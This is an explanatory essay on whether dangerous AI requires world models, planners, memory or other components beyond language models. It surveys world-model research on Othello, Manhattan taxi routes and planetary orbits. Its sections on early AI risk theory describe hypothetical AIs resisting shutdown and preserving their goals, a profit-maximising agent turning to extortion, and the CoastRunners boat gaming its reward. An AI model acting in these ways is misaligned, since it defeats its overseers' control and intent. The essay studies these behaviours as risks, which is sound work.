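# Whether dangerous AI must combine more than language models: vision, action, memory and other architectures

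## The question, its terms and the picture of dangerous AI before 2020

A language model is a neural network that first learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers then usually train it further with feedback and rewards. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, most of the AI products people use have been built around a language model, and most public argument about the dangers of AI has been about those products. Researchers disagree about whether a language model could do great harm on its own. Some think a system capable of great harm would also need sight, a way to act, lasting memory or an internal model of how the world behaves, or would need a design that does not start from language. Others reply that systems built around language models are already dangerous, or will help to invent whatever is missing.

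The best-known sceptic is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025 and has since founded a start-up, AMI Labs. In October 2024, as TechSpot reported, LeCun dismissed talk of an AI apocalypse and said that language models lack persistent memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. Stripped down, the reasoning goes like this:

1. A given harm requires a certain ability, such as planning.
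2. Language models cannot have that ability.
3. So any system that causes the harm must contain some other component.

The argument is valid, but it requires strong premises. Language models must be incapable of acquiring the ability, which is a stronger claim than that they lack it this year. The harm must also be impossible without the ability, not just harder.

In a January 2026 interview quoted by the blog New Savanna (2026), LeCun said he had never believed that AI systems were intrinsically dangerous, and that current language models "absolutely cannot" plan what they are going to do. About two months later, in a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), he complained that almost none of the systems now acting in the world can predict the results of their actions, and added that this "might be dangerous". The two remarks are compatible, because a machine that cannot foresee consequences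 is unlikely to outwit anybody but more likely to cause accidents, such as deleting the wrong database. An argument about which abilities make AI dangerous therefore has to distinguish between these kinds of harm.

People often pair this claim with a milder one, that the most capable future systems will in fact combine several components. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that an AI needs those components to be dangerous. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, makes a forecast of the milder kind. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a 2026 survey in the AI publication Transformer, quotes him as putting the chance at roughly 50% that "one or two big ideas" are still missing on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. People also often argue that AGI is far away because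 language models are not enough. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander grants the premise for the sake of argument but denies that the delay follows, since the new idea might arrive soon.

Four harms dominate the dispute, and they call for different abilities. Misuse in biology means that somebody uses AI to make or spread a pathogen. That person can already see and act, so the AI may need only to supply knowledge and correct mistakes. A cyberattack takes place inside computers, where nearly everything that matters is text or code. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot readily stop, and most accounts of it involve planning over long periods. Automated AI research could bring the other harms closer, though it does no damage by itself, and a system that did it well might build the component that language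 models lack.

### What a language model does

Before a language model processes text, software cuts the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. A transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, passes those lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information between positions, so that the numbers for "it" can include information from the noun that "it" refers to. A further step transforms each list on its own. From the last list, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again, so a 500-token answer takes 500 runs.

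In pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous collection of text and compare its predictions with the tokens that actually come next. The penalty for each prediction is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the true token, which is one bit if the probability was a half and two bits if it was a quarter. The gradient descent algorithm then slightly adjusts the network's weights (hundreds of billions of numbers in a large model) in the direction that would have lowered the penalty. This is imitation learning, since the network can lower the penalty only by matching what people wrote more closely.

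Reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error from a reward signal, comes afterwards. According to Transformer, this at first mostly meant people rewarding the behaviour they liked. Increasingly, developers set the model tasks with checkable answers, such as code and mathematical proofs, and use a program to assign the reward. Transformer credits this stage with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but says most of models' knowledge still comes from pretraining.

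The familiar remark that a language model "just predicts the next token" accurately describes the mechanism but is a weak guide to the limits of the model's behaviour, because after reinforcement learning the network favours tokens that led to reward, whether or not a human author would have written them.

Very little of this machinery is specific to words. Engineers can turn a photograph into a sequence of number lists much as they do a sentence. Each kind of data, such as text, images, sound, video or the joint angles of a robot arm, is called a modality. Systems fall into five kinds, depending on which modalities engineers feed into the network and what they attach to it.

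| Kind of system | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | A language model whose inputs and outputs are text or code and nothing else | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) |
| Multimodal model | One network that takes in or produces several kinds of data | GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024), which handles text, images and speech |
| Language-model agent | A language model in a loop, with tools, stored notes and permission to act | Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which edits files and runs commands |
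| Hybrid system | A language model joined to separately built parts | AlphaGeometry (Google DeepMind, 2024), in which a language model suggests extra lines for a diagram and a rule-based program deduces what follows |
| System not based on language | A network that learns from other data or from its own experience | MuZero (DeepMind, 2019), which plays board games and video games |

Real products can fit more than one of these rows, and the phrase "language models alone" can be true or false of the same product, depending on what counts as the model. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in 2025 and tested it on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from more than 100 disciplines. Scientific American reported that Grok 4 scored 25.4% on its own, 38.6% with tools such as web search and code execution, and 44.4% in a version that runs several agents. If "language model"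 means one network answering from its weights, a language model alone did not reach 44.4%. If it covers everything that does the reasoning, then arguably one did, because search engines and code interpreters are ordinary software that existed long before Grok 4.

The same choice determines how relevant the necessity argument is to danger. A "language model alone" cannot carry out a cyberattack, because text that nobody executes cannot attack a computer. But the component it needs is just a short program that passes its output to a command line, so in this sense the argument is true but not reassuring. It becomes interesting only when nobody yet knows how to build the missing component, or when building it takes years and a great deal of money.

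Even a component that a company has built and sold may be unnecessary. Unreasonable Labs, a start-up, joins language models to symbolic reasoning because its co-founder Yuan Cao believes that language models alone cannot produce truly new ideas. Its showpiece was a design for a strong, light and flexible 3D-printed sheet, layered like a butterfly's wing. When Transformer's writer and editor gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, an ordinary commercial model, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them. This is a weak test of invention, because they admit to having untrained eyes and scientists had been publishing on such structures for decades. Still, it is a reason not to assume that a hybrid system succeeds because of the component added to the language model.

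### Goals, planners and world models

The arguments that made AI risk a research subject are older than any capable language model, and they started from a different kind of machine. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design" will show certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. His example, in a lecture transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), was a robot that plays chess. The robot can't play chess if it is switched off, so any action that lets this happen is bad for its goal, and a capable enough robot will act to prevent it. By the same reasoning, it will protect the goal from alteration, improve its own software and acquire resources, since all of these lead to more chess.

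Omohundro said he did not care whether such a system was made from neural nets, theorem provers or genetic algorithms. But he defined an intelligent system as one that attempts to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, and he assumed at least some ability to model the future effects of those actions. "Any design" therefore covers any underlying technique, provided that the system has a goal, a way of choosing between actions and a world model (an internal model that predicts how a situation will change, including after a given action). Benson-Tilsen and Soares later found his argument intuitively compelling but "primarily philosophical", and set out to give it a mathematical form in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*.

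In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) organized the argument into two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying in existence and keeping their present goals, because these help achieve almost any final goal. Bostrom thought goal preservation was more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself and need not care about any particular copy.

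Bostrom defined "intelligence" as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", so his definition includes planning. His argument that an AI would try to preserve itself also assumes that it has a final goal extending some way into the future. A program that completes a paragraph and stops, with no goal for what happens afterwards, does not obviously meet these conditions.

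By the end of 2019 DeepMind had a real machine with all of these working parts. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, described MuZero, which learned to play each game without the rules. It consists of three learned functions:

- A representation function turns what the system has observed so far, such as the Go board or the last few screens of a video game, into a hidden state, which is a block of numbers.
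- A dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and returns the predicted reward and the next hidden state. This is the world model.
- A prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy (which moves look promising) and a value (how well things are likely to turn out from here).

MuZero chooses a move by searching a tree of simulated futures. Each simulation starts from the present position and follows promising or little-explored moves until it reaches a new branch. MuZero then calls its dynamics and prediction functions and passes the resulting value back up the tree. It ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari video games, then picked an action with probability proportional to how often the search had visited it.

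Training replays stored games. The system starts from a real position, imagines five steps ahead using the actions that the player really took, and compares its predictions with the record. For a position at time t the quantity to be made small is

$$L_t=\sum_{k=0}^{5}\left[E_{\text{reward}}(t,k)+E_{\text{value}}(t,k)+E_{\text{policy}}(t,k)\right]+c\|\theta\|^2$$

Here k counts the imagined steps, and θ is all the network's weights. The first term is the error in predicted reward. The second is the error in value, measured in board games against the final result. The third is the gap between the network's suggested moves and those from the full search, and the last discourages large weights. The formula doesn't require the hidden state to look like the board. The world model has to keep only what matters for reward, value and choice of move, so it doesn't have to predict every pixel.

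MuZero matched DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero, which had been given the rules, at chess and shogi, and slightly exceeded it at Go. Across 57 Atari games, MuZero's median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,921% for the previous best system, which it beat in 42 games. Schrittwieser and colleagues also trained a comparable network on Ms. Pac-Man by trial and error, without planning. It learned more slowly than MuZero, and its final score was far lower.

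MuZero still played Atari well when its search was cut to a single simulation, so that the trained policy network chose moves by itself. The researchers suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search during training. In Go, by contrast, longer searches kept improving its play, up to ten seconds a move. So a system can need a planner during training but rely on it less afterwards, to a degree that depends on the task. This is evidence against inferring that a network cannot plan because it has no visible planning module.

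MuZero also shows a gap in the chess-robot story. It has a goal, a world model and a planner, and it plays chess at a superhuman level, but it has never resisted being switched off. It could not, because its hidden states represent positions in a game, not the computer it runs on or the engineer beside it. Omohundro's argument requires a world model broad enough to include the machine itself and the people who might stop it, and in 2019 nobody had such a model to combine with a planner.

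### A boat that never finished the race

Other researchers described dangers that could arise in much simpler systems. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) discussed accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design, and traced some of them to a wrong objective. That December, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) gave an example that is still widely used. An agent was trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but none directly for progress round it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

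Google DeepMind (2020) later explained the failure in terms of shaping rewards, the bonuses that designers give an agent on the way to a goal. A bonus can change which strategy is best unless it is "potential-based", which roughly means that each position has a fixed value and the agent receives only the change in value when it moves. The agent then gains no bonus overall from going in a loop, because it ends where it began, whereas targets that reappear give it a bonus on every lap.

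*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) proves a theorem about pairs of reward functions, one that the designer wants and one that the designer measures. A pair is unhackable if a change of behaviour that raises the measured reward can never lower the wanted one. If the agent may choose among all strategies, including randomised ones, a pair can be unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a guide. Useful unhackable pairs can exist if the agent is restricted to a finite set of strategies. Because the theorem is about strategies and rewards, it holds for any learner, with or without a world model. It does not predict how bad the damage from reward gaming will be, and the boat's reward gaming caused no damage.

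OpenAI's suggested remedies included learning from human demonstrations and from human feedback. Both are now ordinary steps in making a language model.

### Services, or more of the same

In January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its language model GPT-2, the engineer Eric Drexler challenged the assumption that advanced AI would be an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he pointed out that AI systems are products of research and development and that they perform tasks. Research and development also consists of tasks, so if AI gradually automates human tasks, it will automate these too, and AI will improve AI without any single machine rewriting itself. The result would be a growing collection of services, including services that create new ones. Drexler called this comprehensive AI services, and on his slides for a workshop that month, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*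 (2019), he remarked that "comprehensive" plays the role that "general" plays in AGI.

Drexler's favourite example was translation. A superb translator would need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology, but its job is only to translate a text and then stop, and optimising a system for that job concentrates its effort there. He concluded that vast knowledge need not lead to strategic behaviour. He accepted that AI services could empower bad actors or help somebody build a dangerous agent. But he thought the incentive to build open-ended, self-transforming agents was "remarkably small", because services would already supply whatever such agents could offer.

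That last judgement looks doubtful. In 2016 Paul Christiano, then at UC Berkeley and a co-author of *Concrete Problems*, described the incentive using the example of a company run by reinforcement learning to maximise profit. Such a company might outcompete human firms at making widgets and also at lobbying and extortion. An owner who wants to make money without supervising the work would get that from such a system but not from a menu of bounded services. Still, the agents that AI companies later sold mostly take on a task and finish it, which is closer to Drexler's picture than to a machine that rewrites itself.

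Christiano's main concern was "prosaic" AGI, meaning AGI built from known techniques, without any new insight into how intelligence works. He put the chance of it above 10%, and thought this justified making it perhaps the largest focus of alignment research (the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend). He argued that researchers could already describe roughly what such a system would be, so they could start work on aligning it. Alignment work would also matter most if powerful AI arrived early, in which case it was more likely to have been built from known techniques. And if AGI did need new ideas, it would probably still use many of the old techniques, so the work would carry over. He assumed that the system would learn by reinforcement, and his argument did not involve language models. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* he also expected prosaic AI to be easier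 to align than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute believed.

Later critics disputed the claim that the work carries over. *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, an essay posted after language models had come to dominate the field, traces the fear of AGI to reasoning about minds that steer the world towards their goals, a picture based on humans. On that view, an AGI need not share a language model's limits, and a language model's good behaviour is poor evidence that an AGI would behave well.

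None of these writers' arguments depended on a particular network design. Omohundro and Bostrom assumed a long-term goal, a broad world model and a planner, but left open whether these would be separate modules or behaviours of one large network. The boat example required only a score and a lot of practice. Drexler's argument depended on how people divide work between systems, and Christiano's on whether the known methods would be enough. The older literature therefore supports the idea that danger from loss of control requires certain functions, but gives little support to the idea that danger requires a special architecture. On the need for certain functions, the sceptics are closer to the early alarmists than either camp tends to notice. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun says AI still lacks world models, memory, planning and reasoning, most of which would have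 been familiar to Omohundro. However, LeCun expects to make a machine with these functions that is safe by design.

GPT-3, released in 2020, had the opposite strengths and weaknesses to MuZero. It had no goal and no memory of past conversations, but it had been trained on text about nearly everything. *Building AGI Using Language Models* (Gao, 2020) suggested that the two approaches could be combined to turn a text predictor into a planner. The language model would list possible actions when asked what one could do in a given situation, and it would estimate their value when asked, for example, how many paperclips one would own after spending $100 on eBay. A MuZero-style tree search would use these answers to choose a step, which would then be translated into shell commands. The system would keep the state of the world as a written summary. Gao called this a thought experiment because GPT-3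 was not good enough at modelling the world. He wrote that the assumption most likely to be wrong was that larger models would be better at it.

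## From 2020: whether text alone can teach a model about the world

GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, according to Transformer, compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. OpenAI had trained both networks only to continue text, so neither had seen or handled physical objects. Two pieces of writing from the summer of 2020 gave opposite answers on whether such a network could still learn how the world works. If text is enough, a language model supplies the broad world model that MuZero lacked; otherwise, a dangerous planner needs some other source of knowledge.

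### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language cannot, even in principle, learn its meaning. By form they meant anything observable about language, such as marks on a page. They defined meaning as the pairing of expressions with the communicative intents people can use them to evoke, and understanding as getting from the expression to the intent. The intents concern things outside language, so they argued that a learner given only expressions has no signal from which to learn the pairing.

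In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It can manage small talk, where replies only have to be coherent. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can still pass as B by replying "Cool idea, great job!", which B used to say about ropes and nails. But when a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from a couple of sticks, the octopus doesn't know what sticks or bears are, and its reply is useless. Bender and Koller gave GPT-2 a similar request, and one of its completions advised punching the bear and running to the store.

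In a tighter version, somebody trains a language model on all the Java code on GitHub, with no examples of what programs do when they run, and then asks it to execute a program. Colleagues pointed out that real code includes unit tests, which list inputs beside the expected outputs. Bender and Koller accepted that a learner might get meaning from these, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them, and they counted this as partial grounding. This is a large concession, because ordinary text is full of similar records, such as exam questions with answers or commands followed by what the computer printed. A network doesn't need to be told which part is the result, since predicting that part correctly reduces its training error.

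Bender and Koller's weakest premise is that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep fooling A, since people always find new things to talk about. They left out the possibility that it might work out a compact description of whatever produces the messages, and use that to compute replies to messages unlike any it had seen. An octopus that had read enough about bears, levers and sharpened wood might give A good advice without being able to pick a stick out of a pile of objects.

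Bender and Koller also thought that correctly completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". GPT-2's answers included seven, six and ten. But GPT-3, which was also trained only on text, could already add two-digit numbers.

The point about reference holds up better. A text-only model cannot connect the word "coconut" to the object in front of it, which is a serious handicap for a robot but matters much less for an attack on a computer network. Bender and Koller themselves include bank accounts and computer file systems among the things that intents can be about, and programs already handle those as text. They also limited the argument to systems trained only to predict strings, so as stated it does not cover current products, which developers train further with human feedback and automatically checked answers.

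### Prediction as a route to a world model

Leo Gao's *Building AGI Using Language Models*, the sketch of a planner built on GPT-3, relied on an argument about why a text predictor would contain a world model at all. The average penalty in pretraining cannot fall below the entropy of text,

$$H(X)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(X)\right]$$

which is the surprise that remains even for a perfect predictor. A network lowers its penalty first by learning spelling and grammar, because these affect nearly every token. Once it has them, the remaining ways to improve are to stay on topic, to avoid contradictions and finally to predict what people and objects will do. In the limit, Gao wrote, "Predicting text is equivalent to AI."

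He also gave a way to estimate how little the later improvements change the number that training minimises. If a user has to generate N samples, each L tokens long, to find one of the desired quality, the model must improve by roughly log₂(N)/L bits per token to produce that quality every time. For the best of eight samples of 100 tokens, that is 0.03 bits per token, a tiny change in prediction that a reader would notice at once. So a small improvement in prediction may make the text much more sensible, but training also pushes the model much less strongly towards a correct picture of the world than towards correct spelling.

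Gao split his riskiest assumption into two questions. He thought developers would "most likely" get close to the entropy of text, but said nobody knew how close they had to get before the world model was good enough to plan with. He expected models to learn much more efficiently from text than from pictures, since an image model might need several orders of magnitude more resources to learn the same complex ideas.

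### A board game without a board

It was hard to tell whether text alone had taught GPT-3 about the world, because nobody could specify what a correct internal model of everything would look like. Researchers turned to tiny worlds that they could describe completely.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) says the term "world model" is still ambiguous, and in these experiments it covers at least two things. One is a representation of the current state, such as the position of every piece on a board. The other is the ability to predict what an action will change, which a planner needs.

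Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, looked for the first kind in Othello, a game in which players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip the opponent's discs by trapping them in a line. They trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of moves, written with a different token for each of the 60 squares where a player can place a disc. They gave the network no rules and no information about the board, such as which squares are next to each other. After training, the move it rated most likely was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

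To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the network without the games that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. The retrained network made illegal moves 0.02% of the time in tests that included those games.

They next trained probes, which are small separate classifiers, to work out from the network's internal numbers whether each square was black, white or empty. The best probe was wrong on 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe was wrong on about 26% when applied to an untrained network, so the low error depended mostly on what the network had learned in training. Simple linear probes failed, with error rates above 20%, although *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found a linear version of the board in the same network.

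A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the board inside the network, and showed that the network used it to predict moves. They adjusted the network's internal numbers until the probe's reading of one disc changed to the other colour, let the network finish its calculation and compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions contained on average 0.12 errors, against 2.68 without the adjustment. Over another 1,000 positions that could never arise in legal play, the average was 0.06.

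Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that all of them learned the board layout, with very similar internal features. The result is solid for Othello, but the training games were random and practically unlimited, which made them unusually good training data. A version trained on about 112,000 championship games made illegal moves 5.17% of the time, and the best probe of it was wrong on 9.4% of squares.

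### Directions around Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, showed why good predictions can be misleading. They proved that in a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, a model that is exactly right about which next tokens are possible has recovered the whole world, which is a simple case of Gao's limit. A model that is only nearly right has no such guarantee. For example, in a version of Connect-4 with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, played until the board is full, a program that picks columns at random without tracking the board will suggest a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are hardly ever full.

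They therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes end at the same street corner, the same onward journeys should be possible from both; if they end at different corners, at least one onward journey should be possible from only one of them. They applied these tests to transformers trained from scratch on routes through Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N NW NE". One transformer learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and a third from 91 million random walks.

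All three networks gave valid directions at least 96% of the time, and the first found the shortest route in 97% of cases. Vafa and colleagues also checked whether each network allowed the same continuations after two different routes to the same corner, but the scores were only 0.10, 0.05 and 0.50 out of 1. The researchers then drew the map implied by the third network's directions, which had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. They drew another map from correct directions with turns corrupted at random, at the network's error rate, and it looked much closer to the real one.

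The problem showed up in practice when the researchers forced detours. After they replaced 1% of the turns with the legal turn that the first network rated least likely, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in general-purpose language models. GPT-4 solved all of their puzzles about how three people are seated, but scored only 0.21 on a test of whether it treated two sets of clues alike when they allowed the same seatings.

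In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) looked inside the networks and found that the random-walk network contained an accurate map of Manhattan. For two years, people had cited Vafa and colleagues' drawing of that network's map as evidence that language models do not learn real world models, a conclusion that was wrong for this network. Its internal numbers reliably identified 99.6% of intersections, and the researchers could recover 89.2% of the streets between them. When they changed the network's record of the taxi's position to a different corner next to the destination, the network chose the right turn for the new corner in 93% of test scenes.

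The network went wrong when it lost track of its location on the map. It had to store over 4,500 intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their codes overlapped. On long rides with the destination still far away, the signal for the current corner weakened, and the code for another corner could override it. Such situations were rare in training, where rides typically began nine moves from their goal, but Vafa's tests used pairs of places typically 32 moves apart. The network's mistakes were concentrated in these unfamiliar situations, which also explains why random corruption produced a better map. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct corner, the share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

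The other two networks really did have poor maps.

| Training routes | Valid routes without detours | Intersections reliably identified | Streets recovered | Success when most turns are forced detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Shortest, with simulated traffic | 96% | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The first column comes from Vafa and colleagues and the rest from Beckmann and colleagues. The network trained on efficient routes was excellent at finding them but had almost no map, presumably because its training data rarely showed what happens off the best path. The third network learned far more about the map from wandering routes. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to get a world model from human writing, since much of what people publish gives the finished result and leaves out the mistakes made along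 the way.

The training objective also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) added a second task, predicting the network's own next internal state. When Beckmann and colleagues compared a matched pair of smaller networks, the added task raised the share of recovered streets from 81.9% to 94.8%. The network was still a transformer reading a list of turns, with no separate map module.

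### Do small errors grow?

Sceptics also have a more general argument against relying on next-token prediction. In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026) point out that if each step is right with probability p, the chance that n steps are all right is pⁿ. At 99% per step, a chain of 100 steps is entirely correct only 37% of the time. The argument assumes that one mistake ruins the whole chain. In the Manhattan network most mistakes were harmless, because the intersections it confused tended to allow the same turns, and it usually found its place again by using its record of earlier positions. Whether errors build up depends on whether a system can recover from them, and how often a given system does so has to be measured.

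Alaswad and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they wrote the rules of a new game, FLUX, in ordinary English and turned them into a simulator. Agents that had practised in the simulator by reinforcement learning won about 79% of games, while language models working from text won 11%. The language models made invalid moves and lost track of the state of play. The comparison was uneven because only the reinforcement-learning agents had trained on the game, but it does show that fluent models could still be bad at keeping track of an unfamiliar game in 2026. However, the simulator came from the written rules, so the text contained the information that the language models failed to use.

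### Orbits without gravity

A network can also predict well by using the wrong kind of model. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), which Vafa co-wrote, trained a transformer on the paths of planets, and it predicted them accurately. To see what it would infer from a small amount of new information, the researchers then adapted it to predict the force on a planet. Its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity.

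Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the earlier study had prepared its data. That study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring positions were as unrelated as two random words. Even after 20 billion tokens, the network represented only roughly which positions were close together. Without accurate distances, it could hardly learn a force that depends on distance.

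Liu and colleagues gave the network the coordinates as plain numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The network then learned to fit an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler did. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it began to represent forces, as Newton did. These are minor changes to an ordinary transformer, so the architecture itself was not the obstacle. But the researchers chose the short window because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only the last two positions, so finding an unknown law would be harder.

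### Colour, space and pictures

None of these networks was trained on English. Evidence about models trained on ordinary language is less clear, because researchers cannot compare everything a model has learned with a known map.

Colour is a natural test because a text-only model gets no visual input. Li and colleagues describe two early studies. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and others examined BERT, a Google language model from 2018, and found that the arrangement of its internal codes for colours was related to a standard three-dimensional colour space. In 2022 Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick found that language models could learn from prompts to map words for colours and directions onto a simple grounded world. Text about colours apparently contains a good deal of information about which ones look alike.

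In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) studied spatial relations by giving a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2 sentences such as "The cup is above the table." They tested whether "above" and "below" correspond to opposite directions among the model's internal numbers, and whether adding the directions for "above" and "left" gives the direction for "diagonally above and left". Linear probes recovered the relations almost perfectly. The geometry was less convincing, because in the model's full internal space the sum of two directions missed the combined one by 67 degrees on average. The error fell to 6 degrees only after the researchers compressed the data into the few dimensions that varied most.

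Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model has a linear spatial world model and report that it uses these directions in its predictions. Their conclusion seems too strong. Every test sentence contained the relation word, so a probe could succeed partly by detecting that word in the input. Compression also removes most of the ways two directions can differ. The study does support the weaker claim that a text-trained model organises words about space in a roughly spatial way. It covers stationary objects and provides little evidence about whether the model can predict what happens to an object on a table when somebody pulls the table away.

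*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) investigates why language models trained only on text seem to acquire strong expectations about the visual world. It cites earlier work in which such models' internal representations helped with purely visual tasks. The researchers varied the size of the models and the amount and kind of text, then attached components for processing images. To prepare a model for learning to see, they recommend a mixture of text that is heavy on reasoning but includes some visual description.

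This kind of head start weakens the octopus argument, although it doesn't give a network sight. If text gives the network an organised structure that images can be mapped onto, learning to link words to objects may take relatively little extra training. OpenAI later measured what vision adds to GPT-4 by giving it the same exams with and without image input.

### A theorem about capable agents

All of this evidence comes from looking inside particular networks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) instead proved, in *General agents contain world models*, that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain a world model, whatever its design.

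They assume an environment with a finite number of states and rules that never change, in which the agent can see the current state and reach any state from any other. If the agent takes action a in state s, the environment moves to state s′ with probability P. They define a world model as an estimate P̂ of all these probabilities.

The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions without randomness. A goal may consist of several sub-goals in order, such as fetching a tool and then repairing a machine, and it may offer alternatives. Its depth n is the largest number of sub-goals in any one alternative. The agent's failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent: if the best agent would succeed with probability 0.8 and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed with probability at least 0.72. For an agent that meets this standard on all goals up to depth n, with n greater than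 1, its choices alone determine an estimate that satisfies

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof is a procedure for extracting the estimate by asking the agent to place bets. Suppose pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability.

1. Describe a task in which the agent goes to the button, presses it, sees what happens and comes back, n times in all.
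2. Offer two ways to succeed. Under the first, the door must open at most r times. Under the second, it must open more than r times.
3. A good agent pursues whichever is more likely, and its actions reveal which one that is.
4. Raise r from zero. At some point the agent switches from the second option to the first, and for a perfect agent this happens at the median number of openings, which is about P × (n + 1).

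If the switch comes at r = 30 when n is 100, the door opens about 30% of the time. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, which makes the estimate less precise. Repeating the procedure for every state and action yields the full model, without access to the agent's internal numbers.

For an outcome with a probability of one half, the bound limits the error of an agent with a 10% failure rate on goals of depth 51 to about 0.11. If the goals are ten times as long, the bound is about the same for an agent with a 90% failure rate, so even occasional success at very long tasks requires accurate knowledge. For a rare outcome with a probability of one in a thousand, however, the first agent's error could be almost seven times the probability, so that agent might not represent the outcome at all.

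Richens and colleagues also proved an exception to the theorem. If an agent only ever has to get the right result immediately after its first action, nobody can extract any information about the probabilities from its behaviour, even if it behaves perfectly. They then tested the theorem on simulated agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's assumptions, yet the average error of the extracted model still shrank as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extended the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, although the models that can be extracted from randomised agents are less accurate.

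This does not show that any particular language model has an accurate picture of the world. The bound depends on δ and n, which nobody has measured for a language model across the huge range of possible real-world goals. Nobody knows how well the best possible agent would do on those goals, either. The theorem also doesn't cover a network that merely continues text, because such a network isn't pursuing goals. For agents the theorem does cover, Richens and colleagues prove only that an agent's behaviour encodes the information, not that the agent uses it to plan.

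They see their result as a reason to build explicit world models, since learning one is unavoidable. But it equally supports people who don't want a separate module, because an agent of any design that becomes good enough at long tasks will have learned a world model. The theorem rules out a highly capable general agent that has no model of how its environment works.

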